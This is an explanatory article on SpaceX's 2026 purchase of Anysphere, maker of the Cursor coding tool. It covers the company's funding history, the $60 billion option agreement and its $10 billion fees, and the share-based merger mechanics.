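# SpaceX's $60 billion acquisition of Cursor

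## Cursor and SpaceX before the deal

On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, completed its purchase of Anysphere, the San Francisco company that made the AI coding tool Cursor. SpaceX paid $60 billion in its own shares, making the purchase one of the largest ever in the technology industry, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*. Since 30 November 2026 the tool has been called Grok Build.

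### What Cursor does

Cursor is a code editor, a program in which software developers write, search and run code. Anysphere built it by modifying Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's open-source editor, and adding language models that write code and fix bugs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025). GitHub Copilot, then the best-known AI assistant for programmers, was a plug-in for existing editors. Contrary Research reports that Anysphere's founders saw this as a weakness and thought Copilot was improving too slowly. A plug-in can do only what its host editor allows, so modifying the editor itself gave Anysphere more control.

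The first version of Cursor came out in 2023. Its simplest feature, completion, suggested the next few lines of code as the developer typed. A built-in chatbot could also write code on request and answer technical questions. Over the next two years the product moved towards coding agents, programs in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and checks the results over many steps, while the developer spends more time supervising than typing. In its statement on joining SpaceX, Cursor described this as a move from completing lines to building "AI teammates" that can take on real work.

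Such an agent combines a model with an agent harness, the software that gives the model tools, context and a loop in which to act. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The harness sends the model the request, some of the surrounding code and a list of available tools, such as searching the files, editing one of them or running a command. The model chooses a tool, perhaps a search for the code that checks passwords, and the harness runs the search and returns the results. The model then proposes an edit. The harness applies it, runs the tests and sends any error messages back to the model for another try. This continues until the tests pass or the model stops.

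Because the harness is separate from the model, a company can put a different model into the same harness, or use the same harness in a different product. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) attributed Cursor's popularity to its harness. SpaceX kept the harness when it renamed Cursor, and now also runs its own terminal tool on it, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

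Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, let developers run several agents at once, on separate copies of the code or on remote machines. It also added a browser where Cursor could test the web applications it had written.

For most of its history, Cursor ran largely on models that Anysphere bought from other companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was using more than half a dozen of them by June 2025. Anysphere also trained its own models, including one for completion and, from October 2025, a faster general coding model called Composer. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained important suppliers, and all three sold coding tools that Cursor's customers could use instead.

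### Founding, funding and revenue

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger founded Anysphere in 2022, while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They first wanted to build AI tools for mechanical engineers, starting with a kind of autocomplete for design software. According to Contrary Research, they found the market stagnant and outside their expertise, and there was too little accessible design data to train good models. By the middle of 2022 they had switched to tools for programming, a field they knew well. Lunnemark had won medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, and Sanger had worked on machine learning at Google and elsewhere. Truell became chief executive. Lunnemark left in October 2025.

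Investors raised their valuation of Cursor very quickly. The figures for the two largest rounds below come from the company's announcements, *Series C and Scale* and *Past, Present, and Future*. Those for the earlier rounds come from Analytics India Magazine and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

| Date | Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Seed | $8 million | – | OpenAI's startup fund |
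| August 2024 | Series A | $60 million | $400 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and others |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | Series B | $105 million | $2.5 billion | Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and others |
| June 2025 | Series C | $900 million | $9.9 billion | Thrive Capital, Accel, Andreessen Horowitz, DST |
| November 2025 | Series D | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | Accel, Coatue, Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, DST, Nvidia, Google |

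Anysphere's valuation rose about 73-fold in the fifteen months between the Series A and the Series D. OpenAI had backed the company at the start and Google joined at the end, so two of its investors also supplied Cursor with models and competed with it.

Cursor persuaded investors with its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $10 million in a month, for example, has annualized revenue of $120 million. For a company growing as fast as Cursor, this figure is much higher than a year's audited sales. Cursor's annualized revenue passed $100 million in January 2025, $500 million by June and $1 billion in November, but a straight line through those points gives sales of only about $600 million for 2025. By May 2026, annualized revenue had reached $3 billion.

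Walker (2025) wrote in *Cursor Achieved 1M to 1B in Revenue in Just Two Years* that Cursor was the first startup to grow from $1 million to $1 billion of revenue in two years. Most of its revenue came from subscriptions. Sacra lists a free tier, individual plans at $20 and $200 a month, a business plan at $40 a month per user, and separate contracts for large organisations.

Sales to those large organisations began late and then grew quickly. In a November 2025 press release, Cursor (2025) said that its users included more than 50,000 teams and most of the Fortune 500, and that enterprise revenue had grown a hundredfold since the start of the year. Enterprise revenue must have started small, because even if large customers had accounted for the entire $1 billion rate in November, they would have accounted for only $10 million in January.

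At the end of 2025, Anysphere did not appear to be looking for a buyer. It had more than 300 employees and had just raised $2.3 billion. Truell said in December that the company was concentrating on new features and had no plans to go public (Nolan, 2025). That month it also agreed to acquire Graphite, a startup that made code review tools. By mid-April 2026, according to Sacra, Anysphere was in talks to raise at least $2 billion more at a valuation of $50 billion, with Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz expected to lead. It received SpaceX's offer first and never announced the round.

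### How a rocket company came to own an AI business

SpaceX, founded in 2002, launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. Its AI business came from xAI, a separate company that Musk started in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and other leading developers of language models.

Two mergers brought Musk's companies together. On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X (formerly Twitter). SpaceX then acquired xAI, effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing. Because all three companies were under common control, SpaceX restated its past accounts to include the results of the other two. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX did not disclose the terms of the xAI purchase at the time.

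The AI division has since changed its name twice, which makes news coverage of the deal confusing. On 6 May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a standalone company and that its products would come under the name SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). On 4 October he agreed to a suggestion on X that the division should become SpaceXSI. He was following the lead of President Trump, who had told the UN General Assembly the month before that the United States would replace "artificial" intelligence with "super" intelligence in its documents, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). The 30 November announcement that renamed Cursor used SpaceXSI. All three names refer to the same business, which was called SpaceXAI when SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere and when it completed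 the purchase.

SpaceXAI's main product is Grok, a family of large language models that SpaceX sells through subscriptions and to outside developers. It trains them at its Colossus data centres. The first site is in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II has more buildings there and in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX describes the whole as a gigawatt-scale AI training cluster; a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station.

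SpaceX had so much of this capacity that it rented much of it to a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 of Nvidia's AI chips across the two Colossus sites. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX told prospective shareholders that it still had enough capacity for its own models. Although a rival was willing to pay $15 billion a year for SpaceX's computers, SpaceXAI had found few business customers for its own products by that spring and had been through job cuts and reorganisations.

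SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX in the second week of June. It sold about 556 million Class A shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*. At that price, the roughly 13.1 billion shares of both classes that SpaceX expected to have outstanding were worth about $1.77 trillion, so the $60 billion price for Cursor was a little over 3% of SpaceX's value.

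Musk kept control of SpaceX after the listing. Class A shares, which were sold to the public, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and Musk holds more than 90% of them. SpaceX expected him to have about 82.4% of all votes after the offering, enough to decide any ordinary shareholder vote alone.

### Why coding mattered to SpaceX

By early 2026, writing software had become one of the few uses of language models that businesses would pay large sums for, as Cursor's revenue showed. The leading coding agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and SpaceXAI had no competing product until May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the company as racing to catch up in a lucrative market, and Musk himself admitted that it was behind.

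Developers seemed to be losing interest in Grok more generally. The venture investor Tunguz looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. In the autumn of 2025, xAI's models were processing nearly 6 trillion tokens a week there (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), which rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's volumes. By April 2026 the figure had collapsed. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and its users switch models easily, so this is weak evidence about Grok's use as a whole. It is better evidence about programmers who choose their own models, the group SpaceX needed to win over.

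Tunguz explains the deal by naming three things a company needs to win at coding agents: computing capacity, models, and distribution, meaning a product that developers already use. In his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all three, while SpaceX had computing capacity and a model that was losing ground, and Cursor had the developers. This explains why two companies with such different businesses had something to offer each other, though it slightly oversimplifies Anthropic's position, since Anthropic was soon renting much of its computing capacity from SpaceX.

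In its prospectus, SpaceX gave a further reason, which concerned data more than sales. Code is unusual among the things a language model can write because a computer can check much of it by running the program and its tests. A record of a developer asking for a change, rejecting one attempt and accepting the next is therefore useful for training a model. SpaceX expected such records from Cursor to improve Grok. It also noted that coding work creates a steady demand for running models, which suits an owner of large data centres. These were still hopes when SpaceX published them in early June.

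SpaceX was also developing a platform called Macrohard, apparently a pun on Microsoft, with the stated aim of creating a software company operated entirely by AI. The project would need a very good coding agent.

SpaceXAI released its first coding agent, Grok Build, on 14 May 2026, still under the xAI name. It worked on the desktop and in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. JBizNews' *Musk’s xAI Launches Grok Build, Targeting Anthropic’s Claude in AI Coding Race* presented it as a direct competitor to Claude Code and Codex. At launch it was an early test version, open only to paying subscribers.

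SpaceX had obtained the right to buy Cursor three weeks earlier, so it was testing its own new agent while holding an option to buy an established one. Cursor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion in the same month. The two products later merged under the new agent's name, using Cursor's harness.

### Timeline of the deal

- **21 April 2026:** SpaceX announces that it will supply Cursor with computing capacity and that it has an option, a right without a duty, to buy the company for $60 billion.
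- **16 June 2026:** Days after its stock market listing, SpaceX says that it will go ahead with the purchase and pay in shares.
- **8 July 2026:** SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5, a model it trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- **14 August 2026:** The merger takes effect, and Anysphere becomes a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX.
- **30 November 2026:** SpaceX renames Cursor as Grok Build and brings its coding tools together under that name.

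## The April 2026 option to buy Cursor

SpaceX and Anysphere signed two contracts on 19 April 2026. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX supplied Cursor with computing capacity and the two companies worked on AI models together. The option agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion.

SpaceX announced the deal two days later in a post on X. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), SpaceX would either acquire Cursor later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together. Granda (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, that the 72-word post left open whether the agreement was binding and whether anyone else could still bid. SpaceX gave the details in its prospectus, which it first made public in May and amended in early June.

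### What each side agreed to

The compute agreement resembled a barter. According to its prospectus, SpaceX would provide time on its clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in exchange for staff, data, technical know-how, prompts and software code from Cursor. Together they would improve Grok and perhaps develop new models.

Each company kept the technology it already owned, along with any improvements to it. If Cursor's engineers helped make Grok better at coding, SpaceX would still own the improved version. Both companies would own any models they developed together, and either could sell or license them without sharing the proceeds. These terms determined what SpaceX would keep if it decided not to buy Cursor.

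Under the option agreement, SpaceX could choose whether to buy Cursor at its sole discretion, subject to its board's approval, and Cursor could not force it to buy. Cursor also accepted what SpaceX called "certain exclusivity obligations". SpaceX did not specify them, but such terms normally stop a company from negotiating a sale to anyone else.

SpaceX had 30 days to decide whether to exercise the option, starting seven trading days after it completed its stock market listing or on 30 September 2026, whichever came first. Cursor would therefore have an answer by the end of October at the latest, a little over six months after signing. If SpaceX exercised the option, the two companies would sign a merger agreement and seek approval from regulators.

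### The two fees behind the $10 billion

Many reports, including Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland, Gibson Dunn Steer $60 Billion SpaceX, Cursor Plan* (2026), described the $10 billion simply as a fee that SpaceX would pay if the purchase did not happen. Granda described it as both pay for consulting work and the largest break-up fee in history. A break-up fee is money that one side of a planned merger pays the other if the merger falls through.

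According to the prospectus, the $10 billion had two parts. The option agreement set a termination fee of $1.5 billion, and the compute agreement added $8.5 billion, which SpaceX called a "deferred services fee". Cursor was entitled to both if SpaceX terminated the option agreement, or if Cursor terminated it because SpaceX had seriously breached it and failed to fix the breach after notice. The fees were payable in cash, or in Class A shares if they fell due before the listing.

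SpaceX's description does not cover what would have happened if it had let the 30 days run out. Under the terms announced in April, SpaceX had to either buy Cursor or pay, so it would presumably have owed the same payment.

In *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*, Garfinkle (2026) mentioned only the $1.5 billion, which greatly understates what Cursor stood to receive. In *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing...*, Tully (2026) more accurately reported a total of $10 billion in "breakup and service fees".

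There is a good case for counting only the $1.5 billion as a break-up fee. It was 2.5% of the purchase price, and break-up fees are usually a few percent of a deal's value. The full $10 billion would have been almost 17%. The compute agreement also committed Cursor to providing people and data in return for the other $8.5 billion. The word "deferred" suggests that the companies saw this fee as money Cursor earned as it worked and would collect later.

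But the $8.5 billion doesn't look like ordinary pay for services either. SpaceX described it as a fixed sum, which did not depend on how many engineers Cursor lent or how much data it handed over. It was payable on the same events as the termination fee, so Cursor would have received as much after two months of work as after six. It was also more than four times Cursor's annualized revenue, which Granda put at $2 billion in April. It seems unlikely that SpaceX would have agreed to pay that much for half a year of consulting alone.

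If SpaceX had decided not to buy Cursor, it would have had to pay $10 billion, but it would have kept the improvements to Grok. The term "break-up fee" is therefore fair about when SpaceX would have had to pay, but misleading about what the money was for.

### Whether to buy or walk away

| | SpaceX buys Cursor | SpaceX terminates the option |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to SpaceX | $60 billion | $10 billion |
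| Form of payment after the listing | New Class A shares | Cash |
| Who receives it | Cursor's shareholders | Cursor itself |
| What SpaceX has afterwards | The whole company, including its cash | Improvements to Grok and joint ownership of any joint models |

Buying Cursor would cost SpaceX $60 billion, and walking away would cost it $10 billion. Buying was therefore the better choice whenever Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX. If Cursor was worth $55 billion, for example, SpaceX would lose $5 billion by buying and $10 billion by walking away.

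Tunguz described the $10 billion as the price of a call option, which is nearly right. The buyer of an ordinary call option pays for it whether or not they use it, and also pays the purchase price if they do. SpaceX would owe the $10 billion only if it did not buy Cursor. It would therefore pay $10 billion if it did not buy and $60 billion if it did, the same as if it had paid $10 billion for an option to buy Cursor for another $50 billion.

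Tully thought the purchase highly likely because cancelling would cost so much. The fees did make it more likely, but they only reduced how much Cursor had to be worth to SpaceX to justify buying it, from $60 billion to $50 billion. If a competitor had taken most of Cursor's customers in May, SpaceX would have done better to pay the fees and abandon the purchase.

The $50 billion threshold is also only a first approximation, partly because the two payments were in different forms. A $10 billion cash fee would have used more than an eighth of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its listing. Buying Cursor with shares would use none of that money but would shrink every existing shareholder's stake, by around 3.5% on Tully's estimate.

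The real cost of paying $60 billion in shares depends on whether the shares are worth their market price. Tully suspected that they were vastly overvalued. If the market price was 25% too high, the shares SpaceX handed over would really be worth $48 billion, and buying would make sense if Cursor was worth more than about $38 billion. If the market price was too low, the threshold would rise above $50 billion.

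SpaceX had also received some of Cursor's help by the time it had to choose, and it would keep the benefits whether or not it bought Cursor. V should therefore include only what SpaceX gained by owning Cursor, such as its customers, its revenue and a continuing supply of coding data, and not the improvements Cursor's staff had already made to Grok. Excluding those improvements makes the $50 billion test harder to pass.

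On the other hand, Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, and a buyer would get whatever remained of it. If SpaceX had walked away, it would have paid the fees and then competed with a coding company that had $10 billion more to spend and equal rights to any joint models. Granda expected such a payment to strengthen Cursor considerably against GitHub and the leading AI developers.

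Finally, the price stayed the same while Cursor kept growing. Granda calculated that investors in Cursor's planned funding round were going to value it at 25 times revenue. At that multiple, the $3 billion revenue rate Cursor reached in May would have valued it at $75 billion. This is probably too high, since investors tend to pay lower multiples as a company gets bigger and its growth slows. Still, SpaceX could wait to see whether $60 billion became a bargain, and if it didn't, SpaceX could back out for at most $10 billion.

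### The funding round that Cursor gave up

To take SpaceX's offer, Cursor dropped a $2 billion funding round it had been negotiating at a $50 billion valuation. Dakota, an investment data provider, reported that investors wanted more shares than Cursor was offering, and that Nvidia and Battery Ventures were set to join Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital in the round. The valuation was "pre-money", meaning it excluded the new cash, so the $2 billion would have bought just under 4% of the company.

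According to *How SpaceX preempted a $2B fundraise with a $60B buyout offer* (2026), which relied on a person familiar with the matter, Cursor was on track to close its funding round that week until a few hours before SpaceX's announcement. Cursor had apparently been negotiating with SpaceX at the same time. If this account is right, the round was still going ahead two days after Cursor signed the option agreement.

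Cursor did not urgently need money, with $2.7 billion in the bank in January and another $2 billion on offer. But SpaceX's terms were better for Cursor's owners. The price was $10 billion above the valuation in the planned round and about twice the valuation of the previous November. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX’s Cursor Bid* (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, the largest outside shareholder, had a stake of roughly 10%, worth about $6 billion at SpaceX's price. If SpaceX decided not to buy the company, Cursor would receive five times as much as the round would have raised, without giving up any shares.

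The other attraction was computing capacity. Cursor's dependence on its competitors' models squeezed its profit margins, as Tunguz noted. The Information's *Behind Cursor’s Deal With SpaceX, Anthropic and Compute Costs Loomed Large* pointed to the same problems in its title. Cursor could escape these problems by training better models of its own. It had recently released Composer 2, which SpaceX described as better at coding and cheaper to run than its predecessor. But TechCrunch's *SpaceX is working with Cursor...* judged that neither Cursor nor xAI had models that could match the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

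The funding round would have bought little of the computing capacity Cursor needed to catch up. It would have covered less than two months of the payments Anthropic soon agreed to make for its part of Colossus. Cursor needed less capacity than Anthropic, but it was trying to compete with Anthropic's models.

In return, Cursor accepted that its price could not go above $60 billion however fast its revenue grew, and it had to wait while SpaceX alone decided whether to buy. Granda still judged Cursor the clear winner. That seems right for April, when the alternative was a valuation of $50 billion, but the cap looked worse for Cursor once its revenue had grown by half.

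### Why SpaceX wanted an option before its listing

An option suited SpaceX better in April than an outright agreement to buy Cursor, mainly because it wanted to pay in shares that did not yet have a market price. Granda mentioned a rumoured valuation of $2 trillion for SpaceX, but valued the company without its AI business at only about $1.5 trillion. The $60 billion price would be 3% of SpaceX at the higher valuation and 4% at the lower. By waiting until after the listing, the two sides could use an average of the market price instead of arguing over SpaceX's value.

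The arrangement also protected SpaceX's cash. If SpaceX had backed out before the listing, it could have paid the fees in shares. It would have needed $10 billion in cash only after it had raised money from new shareholders.

SpaceX could use the intervening months to examine Cursor more closely. It told prospective shareholders in June that it had done only preliminary checks on Cursor's business and technology. Granda thought SpaceX would buy Cursor if the companies' joint work produced a coding model that could rival those behind Codex and Claude Code, and if not, would pay the $10 billion instead.

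Granda was also partly right in expecting the timing to let SpaceX keep Cursor's details out of its prospectus. SpaceX disclosed that Cursor had $3.1 billion of assets and about $550 million of liabilities at the end of January. But in describing the collaboration, it gave no sales figure and said only that Cursor "has historically earned some revenue". Prospective investors had to rely on press reports to judge whether Cursor was worth the $60 billion SpaceX might soon pay for it. Yet Cursor was already, as Garfinkle observed, a key part of what SpaceX was telling them about its place in AI.

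### SpaceX exercises the option

In the amended prospectus of 3 June, SpaceX wrote that it could not predict whether it would exercise the option. It listed on 12 June, and on 16 June it announced that it was going ahead with the acquisition, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a statement from Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis.

This was about a week earlier than the prospectus had indicated, since the seventh trading day fell around 23 June. SpaceX had written only that the contract "generally" set that period, so an exception may have applied, or the two companies may have agreed to an earlier date.

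In April, SpaceX agreed to pay at least $10 billion, but it did not agree to buy Cursor. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* noted that the merger agreement referred back to the option of 19 April and suggested that SpaceX may have made the key decision then, which reads too much into the date. It also isn't clear how much the joint work on models influenced the decision, because SpaceX did not release Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, until three weeks after exercising the option.

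Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's shares closed at $192.46 on 15 June, the day before the announcement. This was 43% above the offer price of $135, and the rise had added roughly $740 billion to the company's value. SpaceX's shareholders would have had that gain without buying Cursor, so the shares they gave up were still a real cost, although Fortune concluded that, in theory, the deal had cost Musk almost nothing.

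The rise reduced the number of shares SpaceX needed to cover the $60 billion, from about 444 million at the offer price of $135 to about 312 million at the 15 June price. Anyone at SpaceX who thought $135 was the right price would have valued those 312 million shares at $42 billion. For them, buying Cursor was better than paying the $10 billion in fees as long as Cursor was worth more than $32 billion.

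The final number of shares would depend on the price just before the purchase closed, which SpaceX expected to happen in the third quarter.

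## How SpaceX paid in shares and closed the merger

SpaceX and Anysphere signed a merger agreement on 16 June 2026, the day SpaceX announced that it was going ahead. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, includes the full agreement. Under the April option, SpaceX could have walked away by paying $10 billion, but it gave up that choice when it signed the merger agreement. If SpaceX then refused to complete the purchase, Anysphere could either take the $10 billion or ask a Texas court to order SpaceX to complete it.

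### A merger through X67 Inc.

A third company, X67 Inc., also signed the agreement. SpaceX owned all of X67 and had set it up solely for this purchase, with SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, as X67's president. When the deal closed, X67 would merge into Anysphere and cease to exist. SpaceX's shares in X67 would become shares in Anysphere, and Anysphere's existing shareholders would get SpaceX shares in place of their own. Anysphere would remain the same legal company, with SpaceX as its only owner.

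This structure, called a reverse triangular merger, is a common way to buy a company. If SpaceX had bought Anysphere's assets instead, the companies would have had to transfer every customer contract, lease and software licence to a new owner, often with the other party's permission. Because Anysphere survived the merger, most of its contracts could continue. Some contracts let the other party leave when a company changes hands, and this kind of merger doesn't necessarily prevent that. Merging Anysphere directly into SpaceX would have made SpaceX liable for Anysphere's debts and lawsuits, which now stay with the subsidiary.

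A merger binds all shareholders once enough of them approve it, whereas any holder could have refused to sell if SpaceX had bought the shares from each one separately. Anysphere had 48 hours after signing to deliver written approval from holders of a majority of the votes, and it had been collecting promises of support since April. Shareholders who objected could ask a Delaware court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it in cash.

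SpaceX's shareholders did not need to vote on the purchase. Nasdaq generally requires a vote when a company pays for an acquisition with new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones, and SpaceX needed to issue only a few percent. Even if a vote had been required, Musk had enough votes to decide it alone.

The two companies also intended the merger to count as a "reorganization" under US tax law, which generally means that shareholders owe no tax on the exchange until they sell the shares they receive. If SpaceX had paid cash, Anysphere's founders and early investors would have owed tax on nearly their whole gain at once. The companies agreed that if their lawyers could not confirm the tax treatment, SpaceX would carry out a second merger to secure it, as long as that caused no serious problems.

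### New shares without a public offering

A company must normally register new shares with the SEC and publish a prospectus before selling them to the American public, as SpaceX had just done for its stock market listing. For the shares it was issuing to buy Anysphere, SpaceX relied on an exemption in the Securities Act of 1933 for share issues "not involving any public offering". These shares would go only to people who already had a stake in Anysphere, a private company.

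SpaceX therefore didn't need to prepare another registration statement before closing. But the law restricts the resale of unregistered shares, so Anysphere's shareholders would not be able to sell their SpaceX stock on the stock market immediately.

### From $60 billion to a number of shares

The agreement fixed the value of the payment and left the number of shares open. To find that number, the companies first divided $60 billion by all the ownership claims on Anysphere, including employees' options and stock units. This gave the value of one Anysphere share. They then divided that value by SpaceX's share price to find how many SpaceX shares to give for each Anysphere share. For Anysphere as a whole, the two steps reduce to one:

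SpaceX shares and awards owed = $60 billion ÷ seven-day average price

The seven-day average price covers the seven trading days before the merger closed. The companies weighted each day's closing price by the number of shares traded that day. If SpaceX had closed at $100 on a day when 10 million shares were traded, and at $110 on a day when 30 million were, the average for those two days would be $107.50. Averaging over several days reduces the effect of one unusual day.

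The table applies the formula to several possible share prices. The top and bottom values are the highest and lowest prices at which SpaceX traded up to early August, according to Google's page on the stock.

| Average price | Shares and awards owed | As a share of SpaceX's 13.18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $225.64 (highest price) | 266 million | 2.0% |
| $200 | 300 million | 2.3% |
| $135 (offer price in the listing) | 444 million | 3.4% |
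| $104.83 (lowest price) | 572 million | 4.3% |

Until closing, SpaceX's existing shareholders bore the risk of a falling share price. An investor whose Anysphere shares were worth $1 million under the agreement would get 5,000 SpaceX shares at an average price of $200, or 8,000 at $125. Either way, the shares would be worth about $1 million at closing, but SpaceX would have to issue 60% more of them at the lower price. Some merger agreements limit this effect by capping the number of shares, but this one set neither a cap nor a minimum.

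After closing, the number of shares was fixed, and Anysphere's former shareholders carried the same risk as other SpaceX shareholders. The investor in the example, with 8,000 shares, would lose $8,000 for every dollar the price fell.

The companies could instead have fixed the number of shares in June, at about 312 million based on the closing price on 15 June. Anysphere's shareholders would then have received stock worth about a third less than $60 billion, because SpaceX's share price appears to have fallen by about that much before the deal closed.

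### The weeks between signing and closing

Anysphere had to keep running as an independent business until closing, but it needed SpaceX's consent to borrow money, spend more than $5 million on a single acquisition or hire anyone on a base salary above $500,000. SpaceX could not withhold consent unreasonably, and if it did not refuse within five business days, Anysphere could go ahead. Anysphere also could not negotiate with other buyers. SpaceX accepted far fewer limits on its own business, and the main one was that it could not pay a dividend.

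SpaceX could still refuse to close if something seriously damaged Anysphere's business, which the agreement called a "material adverse effect". But the definition excluded damage caused by the deal itself, including its effect on Anysphere's relationships with customers, suppliers and "model partners". Cursor depended on models from SpaceXAI's competitors. If a competitor had stopped supplying Cursor because of the acquisition, SpaceX would still have had to complete the purchase at the same price.

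The companies also needed approval from competition authorities. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait, normally 30 days, before closing. SpaceX and Anysphere agreed to file within 20 business days of signing, or by about mid-July. SpaceX would pay the filing fees and lead the discussions with regulators.

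Closing also depended on clearance in certain other countries. SpaceX left the list of those countries out of the public copy of the agreement, so that copy does not show which foreign authorities reviewed the deal.

The companies gave themselves 270 days to close the merger, until March 2027, and could extend the deadline to September 2027 if only competition approval was missing. If regulators blocked the merger, SpaceX would owe Anysphere $4 billion in cash, compared with the $10 billion fee for refusing to complete it. In both cases, 15% was a termination fee and 85% was payment for Anysphere's work under the compute agreement.

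They needed very little of that time. SpaceX had completed the regulatory procedures by 12 August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026), and the merger closed two days later, 59 days after signing. The American agencies can extend the waiting period by demanding more information, but such investigations usually take many months, so it is very unlikely that either agency opened one. This isn't very surprising, because SpaceXAI's own coding agent was only a month old when the companies signed, and the purchase therefore removed little existing competition. The quick closing is weaker evidence that the agencies imposed no conditions, since companies sometimes offer commitments early to avoid a long review.

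### The closing on 14 August

The closing was mostly paperwork, which the companies exchanged remotely. Anysphere's directors resigned, and X67's directors replaced them. Anysphere also had to hand over the code for filing its British subsidiary's documents at Companies House. The merger took effect when the companies filed a certificate of merger with the Delaware Secretary of State.

At that moment, every Anysphere share became a right to receive SpaceX shares. Holders then had to send a form called a letter of transmittal to an exchange agent, a financial institution SpaceX had appointed to distribute the new stock. Restricted stock units, which promise employees shares later, usually after a period of work, became similar promises of SpaceX shares. Options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, became options on SpaceX shares.

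SpaceX gave the final numbers in a second SEC filing the day the merger closed. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) and *SpaceX完成收购Cursor*, a short report from the Chinese business news site TMTPost, both give the figures from that filing. The values in the last column assume an average share price of about $129, which follows from the share counts.

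| What people held in Anysphere | What they received from SpaceX | Value at about $129 |
|---|---|---|
| Common and preferred shares | 389,289,254 shares | $50.3 billion |
| Vested stock units | 1,752,426 shares, before tax | $0.2 billion |
| Unvested stock units | About 29.1 million stock units | $3.8 billion |
| Options | About 44.4 million options | $5.7 billion, before the cost of using them |
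| Total | About 464.5 million shares and awards | $60 billion |

The $60 billion covered stock units and options as well as the 389 million shares. Dividing it by all 464.5 million shares and awards gives an average price of about $129. Dividing it by the shares alone gives about $154, which is too high because it leaves out the awards.

Anysphere's share count in April gives a similar result. On 18 April the company had about 40.2 million shares, counting each preferred share as one common share, or about 47.1 million with options and stock units. Dividing $60 billion by the larger count gives about $1,275 per share. SpaceX's 389 million shares equal roughly 9.7 for each of the 40.2 million Anysphere shares, which implies a SpaceX price of about $132. Anysphere's share count probably changed a little between April and August as employees exercised options or received new awards, which would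 explain the small difference.

In early August Google listed SpaceX's market value as $2.13 trillion, or about $162 a share, which doesn't fit the $129 figure. At $162 a share, $60 billion would have come to only about 371 million shares and awards, fewer than SpaceX issued for Anysphere's ordinary and preferred stock alone. Google's figure may have been out of date or based on a different number of shares, or the price may have fallen sharply over the next few days. SpaceX did not announce the $129 price, which is calculated from rounded figures.

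The seven-day period began on 5 August, when SpaceX insiders were about to become free to sell shares (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*). If their sales pushed the price down, SpaceX owed Anysphere's shareholders more shares.

At $129 a share, the 312 million shares from the June calculation would have been worth about $40 billion. Anysphere's shareholders and staff avoided a loss of about $20 billion by agreeing on a fixed value instead of a fixed number of shares.

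On 14 August, SpaceX paid about $50.5 billion in shares for Anysphere's stock and vested units. The remaining $9.5 billion or so of the $60 billion price consisted of awards to employees, some of whom may leave before earning them.

The $60 billion figure slightly overstates the price because of how the merger agreement treated employees' stock options. For example, if a company worth $100 has eight shares and two options to buy a share for $5 each, dividing $100 by ten gives $10 a share. The eight shares receive $80, but the two options are worth only $5 each after subtracting the cost of buying the shares, so the buyer pays $90 in total. Many merger agreements correct for this by adding the $10 that option holders would pay to the $100 before dividing. SpaceX and Anysphere agreed not to, which saved SpaceX some money. The amount depends on what Anysphere's employees must pay to use their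 options.

### How much of SpaceX the sellers received

SpaceX had 13.18 billion Class A and Class B shares on 28 July. Nordqvist calculated that the 391 million new shares for Anysphere's stock and vested units equal about 3% of that total. A shareholder who owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger owned about 0.97% afterwards.

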